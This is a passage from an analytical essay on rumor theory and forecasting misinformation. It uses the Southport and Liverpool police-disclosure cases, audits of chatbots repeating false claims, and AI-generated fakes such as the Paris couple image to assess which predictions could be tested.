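| July 31, about 9:30 p.m. | | Police send prosecutors a draft statement that gives the religion of the suspect and his parents. |
| July 31, 11:30 p.m. | | The prosecutors' national press office emails its agreement, but the police officers involved don't see it. |
| July 31, about midnight | They announce the charges and leave out his religion. | |
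| August 1 | | The suspect's name becomes public after legal restrictions end. |

In Southport, the police gave the suspect's age on the first day and said he was born in Cardiff, which contradicted the rumor that he was an asylum seeker. The attack on the mosque still came the next evening. This doesn't fit the strongest version of the silence claim, that rumors stop once officials supply the missing fact. The first wording, "originally from" Cardiff, may have left some room for the rumor, since it doesn't have to mean he was born there. Many people who repeated the rumor may also never have seen the correction, or may not have believed it.

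The police also could not name the suspect, because he was under 18, and they had not said anything about his religion. Kennedy told the committee that she had wanted to say publicly that there was no suggestion he was Muslim. Muslims were facing attacks around the country, and Merseyside recorded about 170 hate crimes that week instead of the usual 130. But prosecutors in the region feared that publishing his religion could endanger the trial, and after a 90-minute argument she took the line out.

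This argument took place more than 24 hours after the attack on the mosque, though news coverage has sometimes treated it as the heart of the case. By July 31, three other cities had seen trouble. Releasing the suspect's religion that day might have reduced the later disorder, but it could not have prevented the first riot. To do that, police would have had to describe him fully on July 29 or 30. When an MP asked whether more information on the first day might have stopped the escalation, Kennedy said she could not answer.

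Other officials were more willing to blame the information gap. According to the BBC's *MPs reject two-tier policing claims in 2024 riots*, the committee's report said that Merseyside Police had been in a "difficult position" but that the lack of information had created a "vacuum". Police forces and the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, called misinformation about the suspect's identity a "significant factor" in the spread of the disorder. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, was more cautious. Its *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder*, which summarizes a review based on more than 210 interviews, describes the causes as complex and concludes that the speed and volume of online content helped the disorder spread.

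The inspectors still wanted police to talk more. Tobitt (2025) reported in *Police told to do better to fill information void* that they warned that if forces did not keep stating the facts, "others will take over the narrative". The advice may well be good, but it rests largely on what people in policing and the media thought had happened.

### Liverpool, May 2025

Ten months later, on May 26, 2025, the same force dealt with another public emergency when a man drove into crowds at Liverpool FC's victory parade and injured almost 80 people. The times below come from the BBC's live coverage, the British newspaper Eastern Eye, and a Euronews fact-check by Mared Gwyn Jones.

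| When | What police said in public | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| Just after 6:00 p.m. | | The car hits the crowd. |
| 6:55 p.m. | They are dealing with a collision. Their full statement adds that they have detained a man. | |
| 7:53 p.m. | They have arrested "a 53-year-old white British man from the Liverpool area", and they ask people not to speculate. | |
| 9:46 p.m. | | A post shows a different man and calls him the real driver. |
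| Later | They rule out terrorism and say that they believe the man acted alone. | |
| By May 30 | | Prosecutors charge Paul Doyle and publish his name. |

The description came unusually fast, less than two hours after the crash. In InDaily's *Liverpool parade driver faces multiple charges* (2025), former officers and local politicians say that police had to reduce speculation about an Islamist attack. Steve Rotheram, mayor of the Liverpool City Region, had worried that some people would use any "vacuum" to spread misinformation.

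False claims spread after the Liverpool car-ramming, but no riots followed. *How the Liverpool car-ramming sparked a wave of online misinformation* (Jones, 2025) describes a 9:46 p.m. post that repeated the police description, said it appeared to be wrong, and added "Coverup already running." The post's picture came from a TikTok video of a man joking around in a police car during the parade. Copies of the claim appeared on X, Facebook and Instagram, and several stayed up on X without a Community Note, a correction that X displays when raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

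The police statement came 113 minutes before this post, so silence about the suspect's ethnicity can't explain it. But the statement described "the man arrested", and the BBC noted at 7:58 p.m. and again at 8:49 p.m. that nobody had made clear whether he was the driver. Some of the false posts fitted this smaller gap in the information. For example, a Facebook user shared a video of officers struggling with someone on the ground and wrote that he was the 53-year-old who had been arrested, "NOT the driver".

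Rumors may move to whatever question an announcement leaves open, in which case a more precise statement would have left less room for them. It is also possible that people who had already decided that the driver was not white would have found a gap in any statement. The posts fit both explanations, though the claim of a cover-up fits the first less well because it treats the announcement itself as evidence of deceit.

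### Why two cases can't settle it

Southport had official silence and riots, and Liverpool had neither, but this comparison can't show that early disclosure prevents riots. The events differed in many other ways, and with only two cases, each of those differences fits the outcome equally well.

Contempt-of-court rules in Britain restrict publishing material that could seriously prejudice an active case, because jurors might see it. These rules applied to both suspects, but police also could not name the Southport suspect, who was a minor. Kennedy pointed out that the protocol governing what police and prosecutors give the media was 19 years old, older than Telegram, the messaging service where some of the calls to protest had circulated.

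The facts that police had to disclose also differed. In Liverpool, they completely contradicted the expected story, since a white British man from the area could hardly be a migrant. In Southport, a teenager born in Cardiff had killed three children, and disclosing that was less likely to end an argument about immigration. A disclosure's effect depends on its content, and police may be quicker to disclose facts that they expect to calm people. If so, comparing fast and slow disclosures would exaggerate the benefit of speed.

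People had also organized around the Southport rumors. According to Kennedy, online posts suggested ten places and three dates to gather, and some of the posts circulated in far-right channels. The inspectorate found no conclusive evidence that a particular group had planned or coordinated the disorder, and thought that most of those who incited it were disaffected individuals, influencers or groups. Still, the rumor about the suspect came with invitations to act on it, and I know of nothing similar in the Liverpool posts.

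The first case also affected the second. By May 2025 Merseyside Police had learned from Southport, and the courts had jailed many rioters. The chief inspector, Andy Cooke, thought the jailings had deterred others. The murder of three children is also more inflammatory than a crash that killed nobody.

The comparison also uses the wrong outcome. Rumor theory predicts how many rumors people pass on, but the obvious difference between the two cases is that only Southport led to riots. Liverpool might have produced nearly as many rumors relative to the attention it received, but fewer people may have been willing to act on them. Hourly counts of posts about each suspect's identity would help to test this.

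British police guidance has since moved toward disclosure. The College of Policing's *Forces encouraged to disclose ethnicity and nationality in specific cases* summarizes interim guidance from August 2025, which advises forces to confirm a suspect's nationality or ethnicity in high-profile or sensitive cases where there is a policing purpose. Other grounds for disclosure include rising community tension, misinformation that leads to tension, and heavy media or social media interest.

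This guidance would probably not have changed much in Southport. It covered suspects at the point of charge, and the Southport suspect was charged more than two days after the attack and a day after the first riot. It also left the Home Office to decide whether to confirm immigration status, the subject of the asylum-seeker rumor. In February 2026 the College replaced it with permanent guidance, which covers disclosure at different stages of an investigation, according to Police Professional's *New guidance on sharing information with the public* (2026).

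Researchers might use the new rules as an experiment, comparing incidents before and after them or between fast and slow police forces. But under the guidance, police should disclose when misinformation is already causing tension, so a simple comparison would link disclosure to more rumor, even if every disclosure helped.

### When people distrust the source

Even if police always made a statement within an hour of an incident, some people would still think the police were lying. For those people the situation would stay ambiguous, as it did for many Americans after Pearl Harbor.

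Suppose, as a rough illustration, that importance is 0.9, that silence leaves ambiguity at 0.8 for everyone, and that a clear statement lowers ambiguity to 0.1 only for people who trust the police. The rumor law then predicts a rumor strength of 0.72 during silence. After the statement, it predicts 0.09 among people who trust the police and 0.72 among everyone else.

| Share who trust the police | Average rumor after the statement | Fall compared with silence |
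|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.15 | 79% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 44% |
| 20% | 0.59 | 18% |

When 90 percent of people trust the police, almost half of the rumor that remains after an announcement comes from the 10 percent who don't. The false posts about Liverpool may have come mostly from a similar minority. An announcement may therefore have worked on most people even if rumors visibly continue after it.

A statement could also make matters worse if distrustful people take it as proof of a cover-up. If it raised their ambiguity from 0.8 to 0.9, total rumor in this model would rise only when fewer than one person in eight trusted the police. I wouldn't put much weight on that threshold, since the inputs are invented and the law's multiplication is untested. But the model suggests a statement would usually help somewhat, even with a skeptical public, unless distrust is nearly universal or the distrustful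 do most of the posting.

Distrust of officials weakens forecasts based on their silence more than it weakens the case for speaking. Such forecasts will miss rumors that arise because people disbelieve officials, and these may be common where people have long-standing grievances against the police. The Office of War Information similarly found that denials did little against hate rumors. A forecaster would therefore need to know whom each audience believes, as well as when officials spoke.

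### Data voids and chatbots

Someone who doubts the police, or can't find out what they said, may now ask a chatbot. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so they depend on what other people have published. A data void is a search query for which little reliable material exists, so poor material ranks high. Official silence can create a data void for a few hours, while the only posts about an event are unconfirmed.

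Data voids can also last much longer, and someone can create one deliberately. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, gives the example of Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 instructor whom Russian state media reported killed in a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. Because he didn't exist, no reliable outlet had written about him before the story appeared, and a search for his name turned up the false reports. Several chatbots repeated them as fact. In Donovan's terms, the talkers made the ambiguity by inventing a name.

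Sadeghi is an editor at NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites and sells data on false claims to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots need help. NewsGuard has also done the most regular testing. Its analysts pick false claims that are circulating online, ask the leading chatbots about them, and record whether each answer repeats the claim, refutes it or avoids the question. The headline of NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) refers to the first row of this table.

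| Response to a question about a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Refuted the claim | 51% | 65% |

The last row is 100 percent minus the other two, and it agrees with NewsGuard's published failure rate, which counts refusals as failures and fell from 49 to 35 percent. Chatbots stopped declining to answer, so they became more likely both to repeat false claims and to refute them. Of the 31 percentage points that moved out of the "no answer" row, 17 went to false answers and 14 to correct ones. Among answers that took a position, the false share rose from 26 to 35 percent, so refusing less often doesn't explain the whole change.

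The averages also hide large differences between products. The Decoder reported that in August 2025 Claude repeated false claims 10 percent of the time and Gemini about 17 percent. Perplexity repeated almost half, though it had refuted every claim a year earlier.

NewsGuard's explanation is that chatbots now search an internet full of false material, some of which Russian networks planted for them. The planting is in dispute. In March 2025, NewsGuard found that the leading chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov and colleagues, 2025; also described in Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*) reports a small test in which chatbots produced false claims only 5 percent of the time. Eight percent of the answers mentioned Pravda sites, mostly to debunk them, and these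 mentions were concentrated in questions that mainstream outlets had covered poorly. The researchers found little evidence that Russia had manipulated the models, and concluded that gaps in credible information could explain the mentions.

The two rates measure different things, since each test used its own claims and wording. NewsGuard chooses claims because they are false and spreading, so its test is demanding but is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user gets a false answer. Data voids fit both sets of results better than successful planting does. They also fit Sadeghi's own observation that chatbots handled the massacre in Bucha, which many outlets covered in many languages, much better than obscure stories. Chatbots also did worse in languages with fewer reliable sources. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), a study of an AI service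 for voters before a referendum in Iceland, found little or no trustworthy material in Icelandic for many questions.

A comparison of chatbot error rates in two months of 2025 doesn't support the expectation that breaking news leads to more false answers. In June, when Israel and Iran were at war, 11 chatbots gave 94 false answers out of 330, or 28 percent, according to *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson 2025). Talbot and Olson attributed this to breaking events in which reliable information was often scarce or late. Two months later, NewsGuard recorded a higher rate, 35 percent. The claims differed between the two months, so the comparison can't rule out an effect of breaking news.

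Their main example doesn't fit the idea of a data void very well either. Posts claimed that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese military cargo plane flying secretly to Iran, and the Telegraph and an Australian news site repeated the story. The tracking company and the airline denied it. When NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about the story six days after it first appeared, six presented it as true. By then, normally reliable outlets had covered the story, but their reports were wrong. A data void can therefore end with respectable outlets publishing false reports, and a chatbot that trusts those outlets will repeat them.

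More recent results are somewhat better. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate for 11 chatbots at just over 28 percent. In July, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR asked six chatbots 30 questions based on 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread. Half of the questions were neutral and half assumed that the story was true, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The chatbots refuted the stories about three-quarters of the time. Ordinary search results left the stories unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, and the AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google objected that the questions were rare and don't represent normal use. That is a fair criticism of the average rate, but data voids usually involve rare questions, so these are the right questions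 for finding them.

NPR also cites a working paper by the political scientist Morgan Wack, who found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Rumor theory would predict something similar for people, although a chatbot has no anxiety to relieve and no stake in the answer. If people trust the answer, it fills the information gap for them whether or not it is true.

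None of these audits tested chatbots during the hours when officials are silent. The stories in the NPR test first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and NewsGuard had already fact-checked all 15, so reliable material existed for every question. At 7:30 on the evening of the Liverpool crash, by contrast, the best answer to "who was driving?" was that officials had not said. A closer test would ask several chatbots the same question every half hour after an event like this, and record whether their answers changed when the police spoke.

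## How can the theory be turned into a forecast that could fail?

Classic rumor theory describes the demand for rumor much more than the supply, and AI has made rumors far easier to produce. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey of research on the misuse of AI systems that write text, describes studies in which people used these systems to write fluent, news-like falsehoods with very little effort and adapt them to different events, languages and places. Forgers can now make fakes about small local events that were once not worth the trouble.

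AI also makes ambiguity harder to measure. A realistic fake video of a crime seems to show who did it, so people who see it may feel less uncertain and share it more. Something similar happened with the rumor about the missing student in Boston. A forecaster who measured ambiguity after a convincing fake appeared might find a lot of rumor and little ambiguity, and wrongly conclude that the law had failed. Forecasters therefore have to measure ambiguity before the first fake appears and not revise the score afterward.

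### What cheap production does to a forecast

In the following invented example, a rumor of strength 1 is worth 100 to its maker, perhaps in advertising income, and weaker rumors are worth proportionally less.

| Invented story | Importance × ambiguity | Worth to maker | Profit if a fake costs 50 | Profit if a fake costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained stabbing | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 72 | 22 | 67 |
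| Delayed vote count | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 45 | −5 | 40 |
| Celebrity story | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 9 | −41 | 4 |

A fake is worth making when importance times ambiguity exceeds its cost divided by 100, so cutting the cost from 50 to 5 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05. Only the stabbing is worth faking at the higher cost, but all three are at the lower one. A forecaster who expected fakes only about the stabbing would therefore be right at a cost of 50 and wrong at a cost of 5, even though the audience had not changed.

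If costs keep falling, people will make fakes about nearly everything, and predicting whether a subject attracts any will be pointless. Predicting how many it attracts may still work. Suppose that everyone who fakes the same story shares its value equally, and that new makers join until one more would lose money. At a cost of 5, the three stories attract 14, 9 and 1 fakes. At a cost of 0.5, they attract 144, 90 and 18, in exact proportion to their scores. None of the rumor theorists made these assumptions, but under them a forecast of relative numbers still works when fakes are cheap to make.

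The scores of 0.72, 0.45 and 0.09 describe the audience, so they stay the same when production gets cheaper. If audience interest alone decides what people pass on, hardly anyone will share the celebrity fake once it is made. Researchers disagree about whether that assumption is safe.

### Demand or supply?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded*, argued that demand mostly determines how much misinformation people consume. False stories are already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user sees very few of them. A small, very active group, whose members tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, reads most of them. More supply would matter only if these people couldn't find enough already, which seems unlikely. Attention is also finite, and reaching people costs more than making content. Because people see so much more reliable news than misinformation,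 they estimated that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as the appeal of reliable content to tip the balance.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, defended the argument after the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's population could vote. They found that AI had much less influence than people predicted, and that politicians' willingness to lie mattered more. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that AI caused no catastrophe in 2024 but warn against mistaking this for stability.

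Some writers expect volume to matter. *Industrialized Deception* (2026) includes a survey of specialists who fear that mass-produced text will create a "synthetic consensus", in which many people seem to agree when few do. It also cites Ferrara's argument that checking claims has become prohibitively expensive compared with generating them. Small Wars Journal's *Weaponizing Uncertainty* (2026), by a former US Army information operations officer, describes a future in which hundreds of new rumors a day make decisions extremely difficult, but it offers no data.

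The effect of repetition on belief may be the best reason to take volume seriously. In 1945 Floyd Allport, Gordon's brother, and Milton Lepkin found that the best predictor of whether people believed a wartime rumor was how often they had heard it. But Simon and Altay point to experiments in which repetition stopped increasing belief when people distrusted the source. An operator might avoid that distrust by using many accounts that look like ordinary neighbors.

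Posting more fakes also makes it more likely that one will spread widely. If each fake has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 percent for ten fakes and 63 percent for a thousand. Simon and Altay could reply that only so many posts can go viral on a given day, so a successful fake may just displace another false story.

The two sides may partly be describing different situations. Simon and Altay mostly discuss demand for misinformation from people who want support for what they already think. Shibutani was concerned with demand for news, as on the evening of the Liverpool crash, when many people just wanted to know who the driver was. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more impact where little other information circulates, as in a data void. A hundred fakes among 10,000 genuine posts are 1 percent of the total, but among 20 genuine posts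 they are 83 percent. The demand argument is therefore weakest where rumor theory predicts the most rumor, although Simon and Altay doubt that AI-made content would outperform other content even there.

Volume can also do harm without persuading anyone. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, quotes one who thinks the extra harm from misinformation has a limit. Another expert describes open-source software projects struggling with false bug reports written by AI. These reports waste the time of whoever has to check them, even if they never spread.

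### Ten factors

The law has only two terms, and earlier research suggests that belief and emotion matter too. Starbird, Caulfield and colleagues (2022) published a longer list, *10 Factors That Shape a Rumor’s Capacity for Online Virality*, seven weeks before the US midterm elections. They belonged to the Election Integrity Partnership, a research group led by the University of Washington and Stanford. They wrote one set of questions for election officials, who want to know where rumors might start, and another for analysts watching a particular rumor. The last column of the table is based on the difference between the two sets.

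| Factor | What to ask | In the rumor law? | Can someone judge it before a rumor exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Will the facts stay unsettled for long? | Yes, as ambiguity | Yes |
| Diminished trust | Do people distrust officials or the media? | Partly, through ambiguity | Yes |
| Significance | Would the claim, if true, affect something people care about? | Yes, as importance | Yes |
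| Familiarity | Have similar stories spread before? | No | Yes |
| Compelling evidence | Are there photos, videos, statistics or witnesses? | No | Yes, roughly |
| Emotional appeal | Will it make people angry, disgusted or amused? | No | Yes |
| Participation | Can people add their own experiences or evidence? | No | Yes |
| Novelty | Is anything about it new? | No | No |
| Place in the social network | Have people with large followings picked it up? | No | No |
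| Inauthentic amplification | Are fake or coordinated accounts pushing it? | No | No |

Seven of the factors go beyond the law. Two of these are familiarity and novelty, and the framework's designers think that the most contagious rumors have both. For example, a story about discarded ballots is familiar, and the news that someone found them in a particular ditch is new. Evidence is the factor that AI changes most directly. The researchers thought that the evidence behind a rumor was most often genuine material that people had misread, such as a photograph of a pen bleeding through a ballot. A forger can use AI to make such a photograph without waiting for a real one.

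The framework has no weights and no rule for combining the factors, so it can explain almost any outcome afterward. If a rumor spreads when the facts are clear, an analyst can attribute it to emotion. Researchers have also applied the framework to events they already knew had produced rumors. Starbird, in *Returning to Rumoring*, rated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill "extremely high" for uncertainty and significance, and at least "medium" on every other factor with a fixed rating. Issues in Science and Technology similarly describes COVID-19 as favorable to rumor on every dimension. To test whether the ratings predict anything, researchers would have to rate events before knowing the outcome, including dull events that turn out to produce no rumors.

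### What to measure

A forecaster needs numbers that someone could record in the first hour of an event.

Search volume can stand in for importance. One possible scale is 1 − b/s, where s is the current number of searches for a subject and b is the usual number. If people normally search for a town 1,000 times an hour and now search 10,000 times, the score is 0.9. If searches are at their usual level, the score is 0, so the scale has the true zero that the multiplication needs. But people also search more when they are confused, so the score partly measures ambiguity.

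Official silence can be measured as the time officials have gone without answering the question people are asking. In Liverpool, the first police statement did not describe the arrested man, so a count that restarted then would have missed almost an hour of silence. In an election, the equivalent is the time between the close of voting and the result, which officials are meant to estimate in advance under the ten-factor framework.

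Surveys can measure trust, but pollsters rarely conduct them in the right town or the right week. Under the framework, a forecaster can instead check, for example, whether officials have made mistakes that drew public criticism and whether residents still have a local news outlet they trust. The forecaster should use these measures to score each audience separately.

Ambiguity is the hardest to measure. In Boston, the share of posts expressing doubt fell sharply as the rumor began to spread rapidly, so a forecaster using that share to measure ambiguity could count only posts about the event itself, from a fixed opening period such as the first 30 minutes. Leading questions would still inflate the figure.

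Automated accounts can distort these numbers. If an operator's accounts keep asking why the police won't name the suspect, they raise the measured ambiguity of the subject the operator plans to exploit. The score might then predict fakes quite well, but only because it had detected the campaign.

### Five predictions

With these measurements, the theory supports at least five predictions that could turn out wrong.

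| Prediction | Outcome | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes make up a larger share of posts about an event before officials answer the main question than afterward. | Production | The share stays level or rises after the answer. |
| Among subjects with equal search volume, the more ambiguous ones attract more fakes. | Production | Ambiguity makes no difference once search volume is equal. |
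| Most fakes answer a question that officials have left open. | Production | Most fakes contradict facts that officials have already announced. |
| Places that count votes slowly attract more false stories than equally close places that count quickly. | Production | Slow and fast places attract similar numbers. |
| Cheaper tools lead to more fakes about minor subjects, but people still mostly share the ones about important, unclear subjects. | Spread | Fakes about minor subjects take a growing share of all sharing. |

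Researchers could test the first prediction by comparing events at the same age, for instance three hours in, when officials had answered in some cases and not in others. Age has to be held constant because fakes might become rarer over time even if officials never say anything. The second prediction is the most demanding because ambiguity must improve on a forecast based on popularity alone. The evidence from Liverpool on the third is mixed, since some false posts contradicted the police description and others fitted a gap in it.

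Wack, Schafer and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating Uncertainty*, tested something close to the fourth prediction, using 317 misinformation stories from the 2020 US election assembled from more than 4.7 million posts. States that let officials process ballots before Election Day, which speeds up the count, were the subject of fewer misinformation stories than states that restricted it. This is good evidence for the theory because the delay was foreseeable and the laws that caused it existed before the rumors did. But Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which barred officials from processing mail ballots before Election Day, also had close races, so a fair test has to separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the close race.

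None of the five concerns belief or harm. The framework's designers advise judging a rumor's potential for harm separately from its potential to spread.

### Rival predictors

A prediction can come true for reasons unrelated to rumor theory. The campaigner's agenda may be a better guide to what people fake than anything about the audience. Suppose a client wants to discredit an election and will pay 300 for a rumor of strength 1 about it. In the invented example, the delayed vote count is now worth 135 and the stabbing is still worth 72, which reverses the law's ranking.

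Claims that noncitizens vote in American elections may be a real case of this. Prochaska, Bayar and colleagues (2026), in *New Election, Same Old Story*, report that such claims were a negligible part of their 2020 data but a major driver of election rumors in 2024. The facts about who was on the voter rolls probably had not become much less clear in those four years. Starbird, McClure Haughey and colleagues (2024), in *An Election Rumoring Timeline*, observed political activists and operatives repeatedly promoting the claim that year. The campaigners may have made the subject important to people, as a defender of the law could argue, but then a forecaster would have learned more from watching the campaigners than from measuring ambiguity.

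If advertising money drives the campaigns, they would favor subjects with large audiences, whether or not the facts are clear. The finding that Italian disinformation closely followed people's searches fits this explanation as well as Shibutani's. New tool releases would increase fakes on every subject at about the same time, regardless of what officials say.

Each rival explanation implies a simple rule. A forecaster could predict that the targets will be the same as last month, that the most-searched subjects will attract the most fakes, or that fakes will increase in the weeks after a major new video generator comes out. The law is worth using only if it is more accurate than these rules or improves a forecast that already includes them.

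### Keeping score

Multiplying importance by ambiguity gives a score, which forecasters can convert into a probability only by checking how often past events with similar scores attracted a fake within a day. If about 80 percent of past events with scores near 0.72 did, a new event with that score gets a forecast of 80 percent. Forecasters also have to define the outcome in advance. "At least one fake that a fact-checker documents within 24 hours" is a workable definition, but fact-checkers mostly look at stories that are already spreading, so their records undercount the fakes people produce.

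Suppose, continuing the invented example, that the forecasts are 0.8 for the stabbing, 0.5 for the vote count and 0.1 for the celebrity story. Fakes then appear about the stabbing and the celebrity but not about the vote count. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0:

(0.2² + 0.5² + 0.9²) / 3 = (0.04 + 0.25 + 0.81) / 3 = 0.367

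These forecasts did worse than always saying 0.5, which would have scored 0.25 (lower is better). Nearly three-quarters of the error comes from the celebrity story. That is the kind of mistake to expect from someone who estimated the probabilities when fakes were expensive to make and did not update them.

Three events are far too few to judge the method. If the probabilities had been exactly right, this combination of outcomes would have happened 4 percent of the time, and the average score over many such events would have been about 0.17. A real test would need at least dozens of events, including many in which nothing happened.

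### Forecasts so far

Researchers have published few forecasts that can be checked against what happened. *New Frontiers in Fighting Misinformation* (2025) describes predicting new misinformation as a technology that researchers have yet to build but might base on databases of past false claims.

An earlier study, *Polarization and Fake News* (Del Vicario, Quattrociocchi and colleagues, 2018), did report scores for its predictions. The researchers tried to predict which subjects in the Italian news would appear on pages that spread hoaxes and unsupported claims. They collected Facebook posts from 58 newspaper pages and 17 pages that spread such claims between July and December 2016. Software identified the people, places, organizations and concepts in each post and rated the post's tone from negative to positive. The researchers then trained several programs to identify "disputed" subjects,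 which appeared on both kinds of page. The main predictors were how much the tone varied between posts about a subject, how far readers' comments differed in tone from the posts, and how many users commented on almost nothing else.

For subjects with data on comments, the best program correctly classified 77 percent as disputed or undisputed. The published error rates imply that about 60 percent of the subjects were undisputed, so a program that always answered "undisputed" would have scored about 60 percent. For every 100 subjects, the program flagged about 23 as disputed and was right about 20 of them, but it missed another 20 disputed subjects. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a program ranks a random disputed subject above a random undisputed one, was 0.73, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

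The result is weaker as a forecast than it looks. Del Vicario and colleagues measured the variation in tone across all posts about a subject, apparently including those that came after the first hoax. The gap between the most positive and most negative post also tends to grow with the number of posts, so this predictor may partly measure popularity. A subject counted as disputed if a hoax page mentioned it, whether or not the post was false. None of the predictors measured ambiguity or official silence, so the study is evidence for the rival view that fakes follow attention and polarization. Any forecaster would also have very little time to issue a warning, because subjects usually reached the hoax pages within about 24 hours of appearing in the newspapers.

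The University of Washington researchers have made forecasts closer to rumor theory, but in words instead of probabilities. Before the 2020 election, Starbird, Caulfield and colleagues warned in *Uncertainty and Misinformation* that mail voting would delay many results, and that uncertainty and anxiety would feed misinformation. Events in Detroit matched the warning. Early on the morning after the vote, someone filmed a man unloading a black case outside a counting center and suggested that it held ballots, when it actually held a news crew's camera. Rumors of smuggled ballots spread, and a crowd gathered outside and chanted for officials to stop the count.

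In 2024 the team divided the election into eight phases and described the rumors it expected in each. It correctly expected a significant focus on noncitizen voters, although activists were already promoting claims about them when the forecast came out. The team also expected more rumors on Election Day than during early voting, because attention, anxiety and the stakes would be higher. The law would predict the same, but few theories would predict the opposite. Because the forecast used phrases such as "we expect" and "likely" rather than numerical probabilities, it is impossible to compute a Brier score.

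Prochaska and colleagues studied 568 rumors from the 2020 and 2022 elections and found that about 70 percent contained an actor, an object and an action, such as election officials, suitcases of ballots and a cover-up. They call this pattern a grammar of election rumors and make the most ambitious claim, that it has "substantial predictive utility". But they measured the 70 percent on the same rumors they used to derive the grammar, and most stories about anything contain all three elements. A better test would be to apply their more specific categories, such as ballots that arrive late at night, unchanged to a later election.

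The team did make one specific forecast in October 2026, that the midterms would bring rumors about immigration agents intimidating voters at polling places. It expected this because such rumors had appeared before and the immigration agency's recent conduct made them more plausible. Both reasons are closer to familiarity and belief than to the rumor law. Now that the midterms have taken place, the team could compare the number of these rumors with the number in 2022. But to score the forecast properly, the team would also need to have said how large an increase it expected.

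## Do synthetic-media incidents in breaking news fit the theory?

Researchers have published very few scorable forecasts, so the next best test is to take known fakes and ask what a forecaster would have seen just before each one appeared. The table below does this for eight incidents, rating ambiguity as it stood before the fake. "Gap" is how long people waited for a reliable answer to the question the fake addressed. The ratings are rough judgments made with hindsight, and a bias toward the theory could easily turn a "medium" into a "high".

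| Incident | Importance | Ambiguity before the fake | What officials had said | Gap | What the law predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbed couple in Paris, October 2026 | High | High | Nothing about the alleged attack | Up to two days | A fake that spreads |
| Suspect in the killing of Charlie Kirk, September 2025 | High | High | The FBI had published blurry photos without a name | About a day | A fake that spreads |
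| Slovak election audio, September 2023 | High | Medium | Little, because of a legal moratorium | Two days, until the vote | A fake that spreads |
| Beirut airport on fire, 2024 | High | Medium | The airport was open | Short | Some fakes |
| Pentagon explosion, May 2023 | High | None | Nothing, since nothing had happened | About half an hour | No fake, but fast spread once one exists |
| Irish candidate's withdrawal, October 2025 | High | None | She was on the ballot | Short | No fake, but fast spread once one exists |
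| London march, September 2025 | High | Low | Crowd size and police injuries | None | Very little |
| Pope in a puffer jacket, March 2023 | Low | None | Nothing, and nobody had asked | None | Nothing |

The law fits the first three rows fairly well and the last two badly. In the Pentagon and Irish cases, it can explain why people would pass the fakes on, but it gave no reason to expect anyone to make them.

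### The couple in Paris

The Paris case fits the theory best, and journalists in several countries reconstructed it within days. On October 17, 2026, protests over the cost of living had turned into clashes and looting. That evening Dominique Rizet, a police and justice consultant for the French news channel BFMTV, told viewers that officers were sending him messages about looting victims who phoned police stations in tears. He had just read that someone had robbed a couple aged about 80 in the Place de la République and left them almost naked. According to Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026), an American fact-check that includes a transcript of the clip, Rizet did not claim to have seen the attack, and the live pictures on screen did not show the couple.

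An image of the couple appeared the same day. In *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake*, Summers traces it to an Israeli account on X, whose owner confirmed to the BBC that it was AI-made. The original post was labeled as AI content, and its caption placed the couple near the presidential palace, about three kilometers from the square Rizet had named. Other users then reposted the image without the label. On October 18, the account WarMonitor3 told its followers that the photo showed police helping the couple after the robbery, and gave no location beyond Paris.

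Most of this fits Allport and Postman's theory. The label and the exact place dropped out in the retelling, which is leveling, and the loss of the label resembles the experiment in which "I have some doubt" vanished by the fourth person. Users also changed the story to fit what they already believed. EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Images of Elderly Couple Spread During France Unrest* (2026), which summarizes French reporting, notes that far-right accounts added unsupported claims about the victims' religion and the attackers' identities. Those versions fit Knapp's category of wedge-driving rumors.

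Officials were slow to comment on the allegation. At 9 a.m. on October 19, Leduc could still find no official confirmation (*Rumeur ou drame avéré*, 2026). The same day, the Paris prosecutor's office told the broadcaster TF1 that it had no information supporting the alleged assault, and urged caution. By then one X post with an AI image of the couple had passed 3 million views. The Spanish fact-checkers at Maldita.es published *No, esta imagen de una pareja de ancianos semidesnudos* (2026) at 5 p.m. that day, and Lead Stories published its fact-check on the same date. Checking the image takes little time. Lead Stories uploaded it to two public tools. One found SynthID, an invisible watermark that several AI companies put in their images, and the other confirmed that OpenAI's software had made it.

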